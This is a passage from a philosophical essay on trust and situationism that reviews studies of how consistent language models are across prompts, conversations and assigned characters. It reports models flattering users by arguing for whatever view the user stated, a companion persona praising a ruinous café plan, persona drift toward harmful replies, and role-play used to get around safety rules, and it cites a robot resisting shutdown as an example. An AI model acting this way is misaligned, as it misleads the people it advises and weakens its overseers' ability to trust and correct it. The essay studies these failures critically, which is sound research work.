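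A single question changed what most people did, which a situationist could claim as evidence for her side. But being asked is very different from finding a dime, because the people who agreed had acquired a reason to act. They would presumably have accepted it as a reason if anyone had asked them why they were chasing a man down the beach. The experiments suggest that many people who would ignore a stranger's loss will protect her property once they have said they will, which makes them fairly trustworthy for a few minutes even if they are not especially kind.

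The results fit Jones's and Hawley's accounts better than Hardin's, because the two strangers had little or no future relationship to protect. Vranas grants that the participants may only have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of facing the owner afterwards, but thinks they still deserve praise. Philip Pettit has argued more generally that people who are trusted prove reliable because they want to be well thought of. D'Cruz objects that this kind of reliability doesn't deserve gratitude, and that its failure wouldn't justify feeling betrayed. We can't tell from the thefts which motive the participants had, since someone who cares about her word and someone who fears embarrassment would both run after the thief.

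Moriarty's simpler explanation is that bystanders are often torn about whether to get involved, and a commitment settles the matter in advance. People who had agreed to help were also more likely to notice the theft. However, the promise lasted only a few minutes, and the thing they were guarding was right beside them. Someone who promises to phone every Sunday has neither advantage, so the beach experiment can't show how well people keep promises like that.

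### How other people keep someone steady

The situationist philosopher Maria Merritt thinks it is neither reasonable nor useful to aim for a character that stays steady without outside help. As D'Cruz summarises her view, people's conduct depends on a "sustaining social contribution" from their relationships and settings. Merritt advises people to pay attention to the expectations around them, since these help keep good conduct stable.

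Promises, roles, reputation and sanctions all work this way. Anna's patience on the ward is supported by her training, by colleagues who can hear her, and by patients' relatives who might complain. She has hardly any comparable support at home. If she moved to a job nursing one patient alone in his house, his family could infer less from her record on the ward than they might think. Similarly, D'Cruz's situationist warns us not to assume that a colleague who is always on time for department meetings will be on time to drive the children to day care.

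D'Cruz worries that if conduct depends on such support, we can't count on it when the support is missing, and should credit good behaviour to circumstances. This doesn't follow for every kind of support. A promise steadies only someone who cares about keeping promises, so they still deserve some of the credit. Frequent inspections can steady a nurse who would steal morphine if she could. Her employer can rely on her while the inspections last, but has no reason to trust her.

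Social support can also make people dependable in doing wrong. The railway official J did his job reliably, and the norms of his role helped him avoid asking what was on the trains. In a lecture published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Baier says that trust is worth preserving only if the people involved are doing something worthwhile together.

### Repairing a lapse

Baier also calls trust "easily wounded and not at all easily healed". In *The possibility of sustaining trust* (1994), she describes betraying trust that one has encouraged as a grave wrong. On that view, Anna wrongs her mother by not phoning, because she invited her mother to expect the calls. The colleague whose leftovers ran out did nothing wrong.

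What a person does after a lapse can help show why it happened. If Anna misses a call she promised her mother, she might not care, or she might care but have forgotten. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people who care about such a promise would ring the next day to apologise, and that 20% of people who don't care would do so to avoid an argument. If her mother thinks the two explanations are equally likely, an apology should raise her confidence that Anna cares from 50% to 80%, and silence should lower it to 20%.

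The apology is evidence of Anna's commitment but only weak evidence of her competence. If she forgot because Sunday is her busiest day on the ward, she will probably forget again. Moving the call to Wednesday evening, when she is free, would help more. An early warning would be better still, since on Hawley's account Anna can avoid breaking a commitment by renegotiating it before it falls due.

Apologies lose value with repetition. By the tenth one, Anna's mother may still believe that Anna cares, but she has no reason to keep Sunday evening free. Making up for a lapse also requires some steadiness, because the person must remember it and still regard it as her own. The man whose feelings about his neighbour change several times a day couldn't do that.

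### What distrust adds to unreliability

To distrust someone is, roughly, to expect her to fail at something she is committed to, and in doing so to think less of her. A person can lack trust in someone without distrusting them. Anna, for example, neither trusts nor distrusts her colleagues to choose her pension, because she has never asked them to and knows nothing about their judgment. Nor do people distrust an alarm clock that fails to ring, because a clock isn't committed to anything.

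Losing one's reasons to trust someone is therefore not enough reason to distrust them. If the ward sister learned that Anna's morphine counts had always been right because a machine corrected them, she would know less about Anna than she had thought, but she would have no evidence that Anna was careless or dishonest. Treating Anna as a suspect could also do harm. D'Cruz describes a shopkeeper who watches an honest customer as if he were a thief, and suggests that such treatment can alienate people in a way that leads them to behave badly.

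Suppose a club's treasurer has made ten mistakes in the accounts. If he is merely bad at sums, each mistake is about as likely to favour the club as to favour him. The chance that all ten would favour him is then about 1 in 1,000, so if they all do, the members should suspect that he is stealing. If five go each way, they should find a better treasurer, but the mistakes give them no reason to doubt his honesty.

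Even a thief isn't necessarily malicious, since he may only want the money. A charge of malice needs evidence that the person wanted to hurt someone, or at least was glad to. A colleague who forgets to pass on everyone's messages is unreliable, but if he forgets only Anna's, and mostly the ones that would have kept her out of trouble, he may have something against her. An observer should still check for ordinary explanations, such as that Anna works nights and he rarely sees her. If he also lies about having received the messages, an ordinary explanation becomes less likely, though he may be lying only to hide his carelessness.

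## How far language models vary with context and assigned character

An observer who wants to know whether a forgetful colleague has something against Anna has to wait for him to forget more messages, but researchers can ask a language model the same question thirty times, and it answers each time with no memory of the earlier attempts. They can then add a sentence about the weather, or tell the model that it has just lost its job, and see whether the answer changes.

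A model's answers can vary between runs of the same prompt, after a change to the prompt that shouldn't matter, over the course of a conversation, or because the prompt gives the model a character to play. These kinds of variation need to be measured separately because they would mean different things in a person. We expect an actor to talk differently on stage, but we would be alarmed by a judge whose verdicts depended on which lawyer spoke last. The newest models tested in the studies below include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in early 2026, and their successors may behave differently.

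### Different answers to the same prompt

A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word, or part of a word, from a list of likely ones. It usually picks with some randomness, so two runs of the same prompt can differ. On a long task, a small early difference can lead to a very different result.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from this kind of scatter. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the researchers, and they were testing his idea that more intelligent agents are less coherent. They borrowed a standard formula from statistics:

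error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has bias, while one that is fast one day and slow the next has variance. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it runs from 0 (the model always fails in the same way) to 1 (its failures have no pattern).

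Suppose a question has four possible answers, and A is correct. Write each answer as a list of four numbers, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0), and take the squared distance from the correct list as the error. Three imaginary models would score as follows:

| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
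| A half the time, B half the time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model in the last row is by far the most reliable, but it has the highest error-incoherence. The measure describes what a model's failures are like and says nothing about how often it fails. (For their main results on multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a related formula based on the probabilities that models gave to each answer. The squared version gave similar results.)

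They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on graduate-level science questions, general knowledge questions, real software bugs, and questions about how the model would behave in situations that matter for safety, such as being switched off. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the model wasn't always answering the same prompt.

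The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could have been because harder questions take longer, so the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. They found the same when they split attempts at each software bug by number of actions.

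Making models larger didn't reliably make their errors more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, which runs up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), larger models made fewer errors on every kind of question. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest ones, they became less consistent or stayed about the same, but this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the general knowledge questions.

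Letting a model reason for longer before answering reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, but only slightly. Averaging several attempts worked much better. When the researchers combined o4-mini's answers to a science question in groups, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, up to the largest groups of 32. But averaging isn't possible for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

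On one safety question, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between answers A and B on almost every run. The researchers picked this example because it was among the most variable in the set, so it shows how much answers can vary but is weak evidence of how much they vary on a typical question.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because nearly all their tasks had a right answer and they think the models were trained towards roughly the right objective. They note that if the training objective were badly chosen, bias, or consistent error, could come to dominate. Varied errors also don't imply that a system's aims vary, since a nurse who gets a sum wrong in a different way each time may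 be trying to get it right every time.

These figures have no human counterpart. People remember their answers, so an experimenter can't put the same question to someone thirty times afresh.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

Situationist experiments on people change something trivial, such as whether there is a dime in a telephone booth, and look for a change in conduct. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did the same with language models in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected 60 "moral distractors", 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One text described a picnic and another a foul smell. The researchers removed anything extreme, such as a death in the family, because it might excuse someone from a duty.

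They put each text before a moral choice, with the word "Later" in between. In the clear-cut choices, one option was obviously better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver instead of ignoring him. They calculated the score by dividing the probability that the model picked the option that followed a moral rule by the combined probability of the two options. A model that gave 72% to helping, 8% to ignoring and the rest to unusable replies would score 90%.

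Unpleasant texts lowered this score in all four models. The largest fall was in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, which followed the moral rule over 30% less often on average in the clear-cut cases. Most of that fall seems to have come from the presence of an extra paragraph, since every kind of text lowered Llama's score, including the pleasant ones. When unpleasant texts were compared with neutral ones, the largest average fall in any model was a little over 10%.

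The models' judgments of other people shifted too. After an unpleasant text, Qwen3-4B became over 20% more likely to call an everyday action wrong, and over 15% more likely than after a neutral one. The effects were smaller and less regular when the models judged longer stories from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Images had a similar effect to texts, but a weaker one, in the two models that the researchers tested with them.

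Three of the four models were tiny by current standards, with three or four billion parameters. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, is much larger. The distractors had no significant effect on its judgments of other people in either test, but they did significantly affect its clear-cut choices. Shaw and colleagues compare their results to findings that people help more when they smell cinnamon rolls and less near a noisy lawnmower. The effects go in the same direction, but the researchers didn't give people the same test, so we can't tell whether people or models are more easily swayed.

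The strongest models seem to ignore remarks of this kind. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks for moral advice. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about decisions an AI system might face, and four models: GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated every reply, including its own, from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). The researchers acknowledge that it might favour its own replies. Two people checked a sample of the ratings, and theirs matched Gemini's exactly 86% of the time.

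In some conversations the user also talked about the weather. On average this made no difference to the final advice, even when the user wrote in capital letters. The contrast with Shaw's results may be due to the models' size. It could also be due to the answer format, since Tennant's models could reason first and answer at any length, whereas Shaw's had to reply to the clear-cut choices with a single letter. Another possible reason is that a remark about the weather is blander than a story about a foul smell. The average could also hide changes in individual cases that went in opposite directions.

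A model that never changed its advice would also pass this test, so Tennant and colleagues had the user mention relevant facts too. For example, a user who has been told to expose a resort's unethical practices might say that he has no internet connection and leaves in two hours. All four models then adjusted their advice on the everyday dilemmas, by as much as 0.66 on the scale from −1 to 1. Claude's advice changed least, by up to 0.4. On the dilemmas for AI systems, its advice hardly changed when the new fact favoured taking the action (0.15 on average), but it still responded to facts that counted against the action.

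The effect of rewording a question is harder to judge. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three open models to reason within one school of moral philosophy, such as utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. They gave each model three versions of a question about the same scenario. They then translated the answers into formal logic, which marks acts as obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions. A pair is contradictory if, for example, the same lie is forbidden in one answer and permitted in the other.

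The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the scenario and the school. All three models were fairly small (7, 8 and 20 billion parameters). The versions were also meant to bring out slightly different moral tensions, so some contradictions may be sensible responses to different questions. The translation into logic, which the researchers did partly with AI systems, could have added other contradictions.

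### Whether a model's preferences fit together

A model could give the same answer every time and still have preferences that contradict each other. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that large models have largely coherent preferences. They had models choose between pairs of statements about the state of the world, using 510 outcomes in 30 categories. They reported that the choices were stable when repeated, mostly transitive, and approximately described by a utility function. They also reported that preferences became more coherent as models became larger and more capable.

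Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubted that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves much, so they designed a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. It starts from the idea that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They turned statements from Mazeika's list into ladders of seven steps, each with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. A ladder might, for example, describe the same generator at levels from very poor to excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people revised some of them. GPT-5.5 then checked that the steps were in order, and the researchers kept 100 of the 146 ladders.

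Each model then compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. It made each comparison 20 times, ten with the options in one order and ten in the other. For each ladder and each outside statement, this gives a curve of seven numbers, which show how often the model chose each step over the outside statement. A curve passes if it never falls. Ajayi and colleagues give one example of each kind:

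| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The lower curve fails only because the model chose step 5 slightly less often than step 4. With 100 ladders and 30 outside statements, each model produces 3,000 such curves, and its score is the percentage that pass.

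| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

"Reasoning" means that the model works through the question in writing before it answers. It helped all three GPT-5.4 models, and the smallest gained most, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the middle one in both columns, so these results don't support the claim that coherence grows with scale. They don't firmly refute it either, because companies often train their smaller models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Also, six of the 16 set-ups in the study were versions of GPT-5.4.

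The scores look low partly because the test is strict. A curve fails if it dips at any of six places, and with 20 comparisons per step, one changed answer is enough to cause a dip. If dips were independent and equally likely at each place, a model with a 14% chance of a dip at each would pass about 41% of the time, which is GPT-5.4's score without reasoning. Its score with reasoning corresponds to a chance of about 8.5%.

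Other measures in the same study show much more order. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. The researchers also fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons, using each step's position on the ladder to predict the models' choices, and tested it on the rest. In 91.8% of cases, averaged across models and ladders, the formula gave a higher probability to a choice the model made than to one it didn't make. When they shuffled the steps at random, this fell to 66.4%. So the models' choices generally follow the order of the ladder, but not at every step. GPT-5.4 without reasoning prefers the better step 99% of the time in a direct comparison, but when it compares each step with the same outside statement, it often picks the better step less frequently than the worse one.

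In another respect the test is lenient, because a completely flat curve never falls and so passes. A flat curve is sometimes right, since a model may value the outside statement so much that no improvement to the generator could outweigh it. But a model that pays little attention to improvements would also produce flat curves. Claude Opus 4.6's curves were unusually flat on average, and only 58% of them rose by a statistically significant amount with reasoning on, the lowest share of any model. GPT-5.4's share fell from 77% to 66% when it reasoned, even though its score went up. Some of the good scores may therefore come from models that respond little to improvements. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have given it an advantage.

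Ajayi and colleagues found that models did worst on personal freedom and religion and best on "life and species". They suggest that models reproduce real disagreement about freedom and religion in the texts they learn from. This is plausible, but only one of the 100 ladders was about religion, three were about personal freedom and four were about life and species. The differences between categories could easily come from a few unusual ladders.

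The researchers say that a coherent agent should score close to 100%, but they don't report how people score. Many people choose one option but put a higher price on the other, so human curves would probably contain dips too. These percentages also can't be compared with the Dutch participants' efficiency scores, which measure how much of a budget a contradiction wastes, because the ladder scores measure how many curves contain no contradiction.

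### What a few turns of conversation do

People often work through a moral problem by raising arguments, and the advice they get should depend on the arguments, not the order in which they raise them. Each of Tennant's dilemmas came with one reason for an action and one against it. In some conversations the user gave both reasons in a single message, and in others the model replied to the first reason before the user gave the second. The researchers also swapped the order of the reasons.

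When both reasons came in one message, their order made no significant difference to a model's average advice. When they came in separate messages, all four models leaned towards whichever reason came last. Changing the order reversed the advice on whether to take the action in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Changing whether the reasons came together or separately reversed it in 10% to 24% of cases.

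Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, because more runs would have cost too much. They set the models' randomness to the minimum, but commercial models can still respond differently to the same conversation, so some of the switches might have happened by chance. But chance alone wouldn't make models side more often with the later argument, so at least part of the effect is real. The researchers also chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. A small influence can change a model's answer when its initial preference is slight, and the same percentages would be much more worrying for questions such as whether to help an injured man.

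They also tested whether models tell people what they want to hear. The user described a dilemma, the model gave a scripted reply asking what he thought he should do, and he said that he should or shouldn't take the action. Three of the four models shifted their final advice towards his view, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points on a scale 2 points wide. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. The averages are small, but in single cases the advice moved by as much as 1.5 points.

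The adviser's arguments changed along with its verdict. The researchers also had a model look for passages in which the adviser seemed to be building a case for what the user already wanted, such as wording that would let him go ahead with a clear conscience. These passages were more common when the user had stated a view, and most common in the reply straight after he stated it. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. An observer who read only one such conversation would see a careful argument and could not tell that the model would have argued the opposite to someone else.

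None of these conversations lasted longer than five turns, so they provide little evidence of what happens over an evening or a month. Tennant and colleagues cite research by Laban and others suggesting that longer exchanges bring other problems. On tasks with checkable answers, models performed up to 40% worse when users gave the necessary information bit by bit over several messages. Neither result comes with a human baseline. Human advisers might also give too much weight to the last thing they heard, or to what a friend plainly wants, and it would be useful to know how often.

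### Assigned characters and the default one

A prompt can also assign a model a character. Users ask models to play a strict teacher or a pirate, and companies that sell AI companions give them names and temperaments. *PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how such settings change a model's scores on a standard personality questionnaire for people. The questionnaire scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, each up to a maximum of 60.

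With a neutral prompt and no assigned character, the models' scores hardly varied over five trials. All of them scored low to moderate on neuroticism, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored lowest, at 28. So the models have a default personality on this test, in the sense that their self-descriptions stay much the same.

Then the researchers told each model that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or an office, or that it had just been through one of six life events, such as a divorce or a graduation. They also combined these situations with 243 assigned personalities, created by setting each trait to low, medium or high. The table shows how far the default scores moved in the six places.

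| System | Reported changes in trait scores |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Openness and extraversion up by as much as 10 points, for instance in a vehicle or on a campus |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rises of over 7 points in a bar |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-OSS-120B | Conscientiousness often down by about 2, neuroticism up by as much as 5 |
| CAMEL (agent framework) | Conscientiousness and extraversion down by about 4 to 6 |
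| AutoGen (agent framework) | Conscientiousness down by nearly 20 in several places |

An agent framework is software that gives a model extra instructions and lets it carry out tasks in several steps. The frameworks CAMEL and AutoGen both ran on GPT-4o mini, whose scores changed only slightly when it was tested alone. So the software around a model can matter more than the model, and testing GPT-4o mini by itself would give a misleading idea of how a product built on it behaves. Among the life events, divorce and unemployment changed the scores most. The assigned personality also affected how much the situation changed them.

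Yu and colleagues compare their results with figures for people, taken from research on how personality varies with location. The human figures run from about 0.3 to 0.8 and the models' from about 0.02 to 0.08, but the researchers don't show that the two sets are on the same scale, so the gap may not mean that people change far more than models do. The situations also differ, because the people were describing their lives and the models were only told that they were in a bar. A model that answers as if it were unemployed may be following the instruction competently, as an actor would.

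A questionnaire also records only what a model says about itself. According to *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026), earlier work found that an assigned character can change a model's answers about itself without changing much of what it does in a concrete situation. Zhang and colleagues instead studied the internal activity of a model with 8 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation, such as a conscientious and a careless one, and searched for parts of that activity that responded to one and not the other. The part they picked for conscientiousness was active in 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 careless ones. When they reworded every reaction, it was active in 349 conscientious reactions and 20 careless ones.

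Artificially strengthening or weakening these parts shifted the model's advice in the expected direction across a separate set of situations, and its answers stayed coherent. This suggests that even a small model has something like traits that carry over from one situation to another. It doesn't show how steady those traits are when nobody is adjusting them.

Murray Shanahan and others have described language models as role players that can produce a huge number of characters and have no single identity behind them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, agree that a model learns to portray many characters from its initial training text. But they argue that later training picks out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant, and that users mostly deal with this character. On their view, it makes sense to ask what the assistant is like, even though the same model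 could portray a villain.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared the internal activity of several open models as they played many different characters. They found that one main direction in that activity tracks how close a model is to its usual assistant character. When they pushed the activity away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to claim to be somebody else.

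Lu and colleagues report that models also tended to move away without being pushed when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. The further a model had moved, the more likely it was to behave in harmful or bizarre ways. Keeping the activity within its normal range made the models steadier, including against users who assign a character to get around safety rules. Anna's husband might recognise part of this, since her patience also depends on the kind of conversation she is in, but the comparison can't go further because nobody has measured people in the same way. Outside researchers can't easily repeat the test on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, because it requires access to a model's internal activity, which the companies don't provide.

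## Which of these judgments can be made about language models

Most people can't see a language model's internal activity, so they have to judge it by its replies. The same model can give one person very different replies.

Suppose Anna wants to leave nursing and open a café. The café would take all her savings and need 200 customers a day in a village of 600 people. She shows the plan to a language model in an ordinary chat window, and the model points out that a third of the village would have to come in every day. She then shows it to Robin, a character in a companion app. Robin runs on the same model, but the app's makers have prompted it to be warm and keep users' spirits up. Robin says the plan is wonderful and she should go for it. Later, Anna is writing a crime story and asks the model to play Mr Vance, who sells shares in cafés that don't exist. Vance promises an elderly widow that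 she can't lose a penny.

If a friend had given Anna both opinions of her plan on the same day, she would want an explanation, but she wouldn't hold Mr Vance against him. It is less clear what she should think of the model.

### Testing for an intention

Anna could ask Robin why it praised the plan, but the answer would be weak evidence, because a model can write a plausible reason for almost any reply, whether or not that reason influenced the reply. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test based on behaviour in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would no longer have reason to prefer that action once another action was certain to bring about the same outcome. Someone who waters her plants to make them grow wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway. Similarly, if Anna would have left the car keys alone had a friend already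 been driving her husband home, she hid them to stop him from driving.

The test separates aims from side effects. In one of the researchers' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it. He wouldn't light it if the insurer were going to pay regardless, so he did intend to get the money. The Model Penal Code makes much the same distinction between acting purposely and acting knowingly. The test also counts the steps towards a goal as intended, so a robot that resists being switched off in order to finish fetching coffee intends to stay on.

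Observers can't directly see which actions are "just as good" for a language model, but they can rewrite the prompt so that the outcome is already secure and check whether the reply changes. When a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew one. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to get him medical help. In another example, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until he said the word, but kept hinting when he said "apple".

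Anna could do the same with Robin. The table shows invented results for 100 runs of each version of her message.

| What Anna adds to her message | Runs in which Robin praises the plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 |
| "It rained here all day." | 86 |
| "I'm in a great mood and nothing you say will change it." | 30 |
| "I've just paid for a year of this app." | 88 |

Given these results, Robin's praise was mostly meant to cheer the customer up, because it usually stops once her good mood is certain. It wasn't meant to keep her as a customer, since it continues after she has paid. The sentence about rain is included as a check, because an irrelevant remark can also change a model's answer, and here it accounts for only about four points. An agent can have several reasons at once, so an observer may have to guarantee several outcomes together before the behaviour changes.

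The loss of Anna's savings is a side effect. Robin would presumably still praise the plan if she were going to lose them anyway, so it doesn't intend her to lose them. This doesn't excuse Robin, because the same model spotted the problem with the customers that afternoon and so was able to see the risk. If Robin's written reasoning mentioned the 600 villagers but its reply left them out, the closest human comparison would be the driver who knows that someone may be round the bend and overtakes anyway.

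Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned the test into a score. They gave models multiple-choice problems and counted a model as intending to help if it chose a helpful option and then switched to another helpful one when told that the first problem was already solved. For instance, a model might suggest a painkiller for a headache, then suggest resting in a quiet room once the user says he has taken one. They averaged over many problems because a model that answered at random would also sometimes change its answer. The largest models, including GPT-4, came close to a perfect score.

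Their results for harmful intentions are harder to interpret. In one problem, the model has to help a user get a better job, and the only suitable one is his boss's. It can advise him to talk about his ambitions or to spread rumours about the boss. A model counts as intending the harmful step if it picks the rumours here but not when other jobs are available. None of the models did this consistently. But two of the smaller Llama models usually chose the unethical option in both versions, so by this measure they didn't intend it. Ward and colleagues suggest that these models reasoned badly or had a higher tolerance for unethical behaviour. In either case, passing this test doesn't show that a model is safe to take advice from. The models tested are also more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

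The test can go wrong in other ways too. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the mention of explosives may have made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. One could check by naming C-4 without saying what the user knows. If GPT-4 still refused, then its original refusal had nothing to do with whether the user would learn to make C-4.

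Another problem is that the test detects only aims at outcomes. Suppose Robin praises the plan simply because its instructions say to be warm. No added sentence about Anna's mood will stop the praise, because Robin is trying to be warm, and only a warm reply does that. People act this way too: someone who says "thank you" out of politeness would say it whatever happened next. So a model that passes every version of the test may still be acting on a rule.

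Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test matches their definition of intention when an agent makes the best choice under every possible change to its situation. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting this condition. The variation in models' answers makes that doubtful in general, but the test requires only that a model answer the same prompt in much the same way each time, not that its conversations be consistent with one another. Running the prompt enough times will show whether its answers are that stable.

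### Playing a villain

An actor who plays Iago lies to Othello every night without showing any ill will, because the lies do no harm and the audience knows it is watching a play. The model passes Ward's test in the same way when it plays Mr Vance. If Anna told it that she knew the shares were worthless, it would still write his promises, so it wasn't trying to make her believe them.

The judgment changes if there is a real victim. Suppose a director hands an actor a telephone and tells him to rehearse Vance's sales pitch, but the widow on the line is real. The actor has an excuse because he didn't know, and the director is the one with ill will. If the widow then reads out her bank details and mentions her late husband by name, the actor ought to start wondering whether she is real. If he carries on, he shows at least indifference to her. Similarly, a user could ask a model to play Vance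 and then paste its lines into messages to a real person. At first the model has the same excuse as the actor. It has much less of an excuse if the user supplies a real-looking account number and asks for an answer to that person's latest doubts.

Models are in a worse position than actors to notice this, because they have only the text, and whoever wrote it may be lying. But Vranas's point about Milgram's participants applies here too. Someone who merely suspects that the shocks are fake shouldn't give them, and a model with good reason to suspect that a widow is real shouldn't keep persuading her. Some content is also harmful even when the setting is fictional. A false promise to an invented widow hurts nobody, but instructions for making a bomb still work when a character reads them out.

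Robin is also a character, but Anna was sincerely asking about her savings, not requesting fiction. Robin is more like an actor whom a restaurant hires to play a cheerful host. He can pretend to remember the guests from last year, but if one of them asks whether the dessert contains nuts, he has to drop the act or find out. Robin could have stayed warm and still mentioned the villagers.

The host could also have refused the job, but Robin didn't choose to be Robin. The app's makers wrote the prompt, and the company that trained the model decided how readily it would follow such prompts. MacIntyre blamed the railway official J partly because J had helped make himself into someone who didn't ask questions. A model has not shaped its own character to a comparable degree, so more of the blame for a bad character belongs to the people who designed it.

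### Who the verdict is about

The comparison with actors assumes that there is somebody behind the part, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model has anyone behind the parts it plays, or whether the parts themselves are anyone. Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the companion who seems to be present throughout a chat is an illusion. Each reply is a separate event, and data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might produce three successive replies, with only the transcript connecting them. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) answer that the character exists in the conversation, not in any one machine. They argue that by Dennett's standard it plausibly has beliefs and desires, because crediting it with them is the best way to predict it. Two people who tried to predict Robin would correct their guesses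 against its replies and end up with similar ones, whereas two castaways who tried to predict the moods of Wilson, the volleyball a stranded man talks to in the film *Cast Away*, would have no reason to agree.

Keeling and Street also explain why human role-play is different. Two friends playing Dungeons and Dragons may speak as a queen and a bard, but the players' own beliefs and wishes are enough to predict everything the characters do, so we don't need to count four minds. They doubt that a language model has a mind apart from its characters, in which case it can't play Vance the way an actor plays Iago. If they are right, Vance is innocent because he has no real victim, not because a well-meaning performer is playing him.

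Their view would also make the model's inconsistency less puzzling, because the chat assistant and Robin might be two characters rather than one that changed its mind. They suggest that a sudden change mid-conversation, such as when a user forces one with a trick prompt, may replace one character with another, while a gradual change may not. They admit that a thin character may not count as a mind. If a model has only been told to be a pirate, saying that it predicts what a pirate would say may explain its replies just as well as treating the pirate as a mind. They argue only that their position is plausible if Dennett is right about minds, and they take no view on whether the characters are conscious. Even if the assistant and Robin are two characters, Anna has a practical reason to judge the model as a whole, because the same company trained it for both the chat window and the app.

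### What would count as a motive

A model's motive is harder to judge than its intention, because a motive is a concern, and nobody knows whether models have concerns in the sense that people do. Observers can still find out what changes a model's behavior, which is also how they work out people's motives.

According to Arpaly, how deeply someone cares shows partly in how much it takes to stop her from acting on that concern. In the chat window, the model warned Anna without any encouragement, but a short instruction about keeping spirits up stopped it. If the warning came from concern for Anna, the concern was shallow, like that of the donor who gives only when nothing is troubling her. An observer should raise the stakes before concluding this. Anna could tell Robin she is signing the lease in the morning. If the model now brings up the villagers, something in it gives weight to her interests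 and can override the instruction. If it still cheers her on, it is behaving as an indifferent person would.

An observer can give a model fifty versions of this question, varying Anna's possible loss from an afternoon to a house, and find how much must be at stake before the model warns her. No one could test Huckleberry Finn this way. But the test measures only how much weight Anna's interests have in the model's replies. Resentment, as Strawson describes it, is a response to an attitude. If nothing in the model amounts to an attitude, Anna may have reason to complain about Robin even though there is no one to resent.

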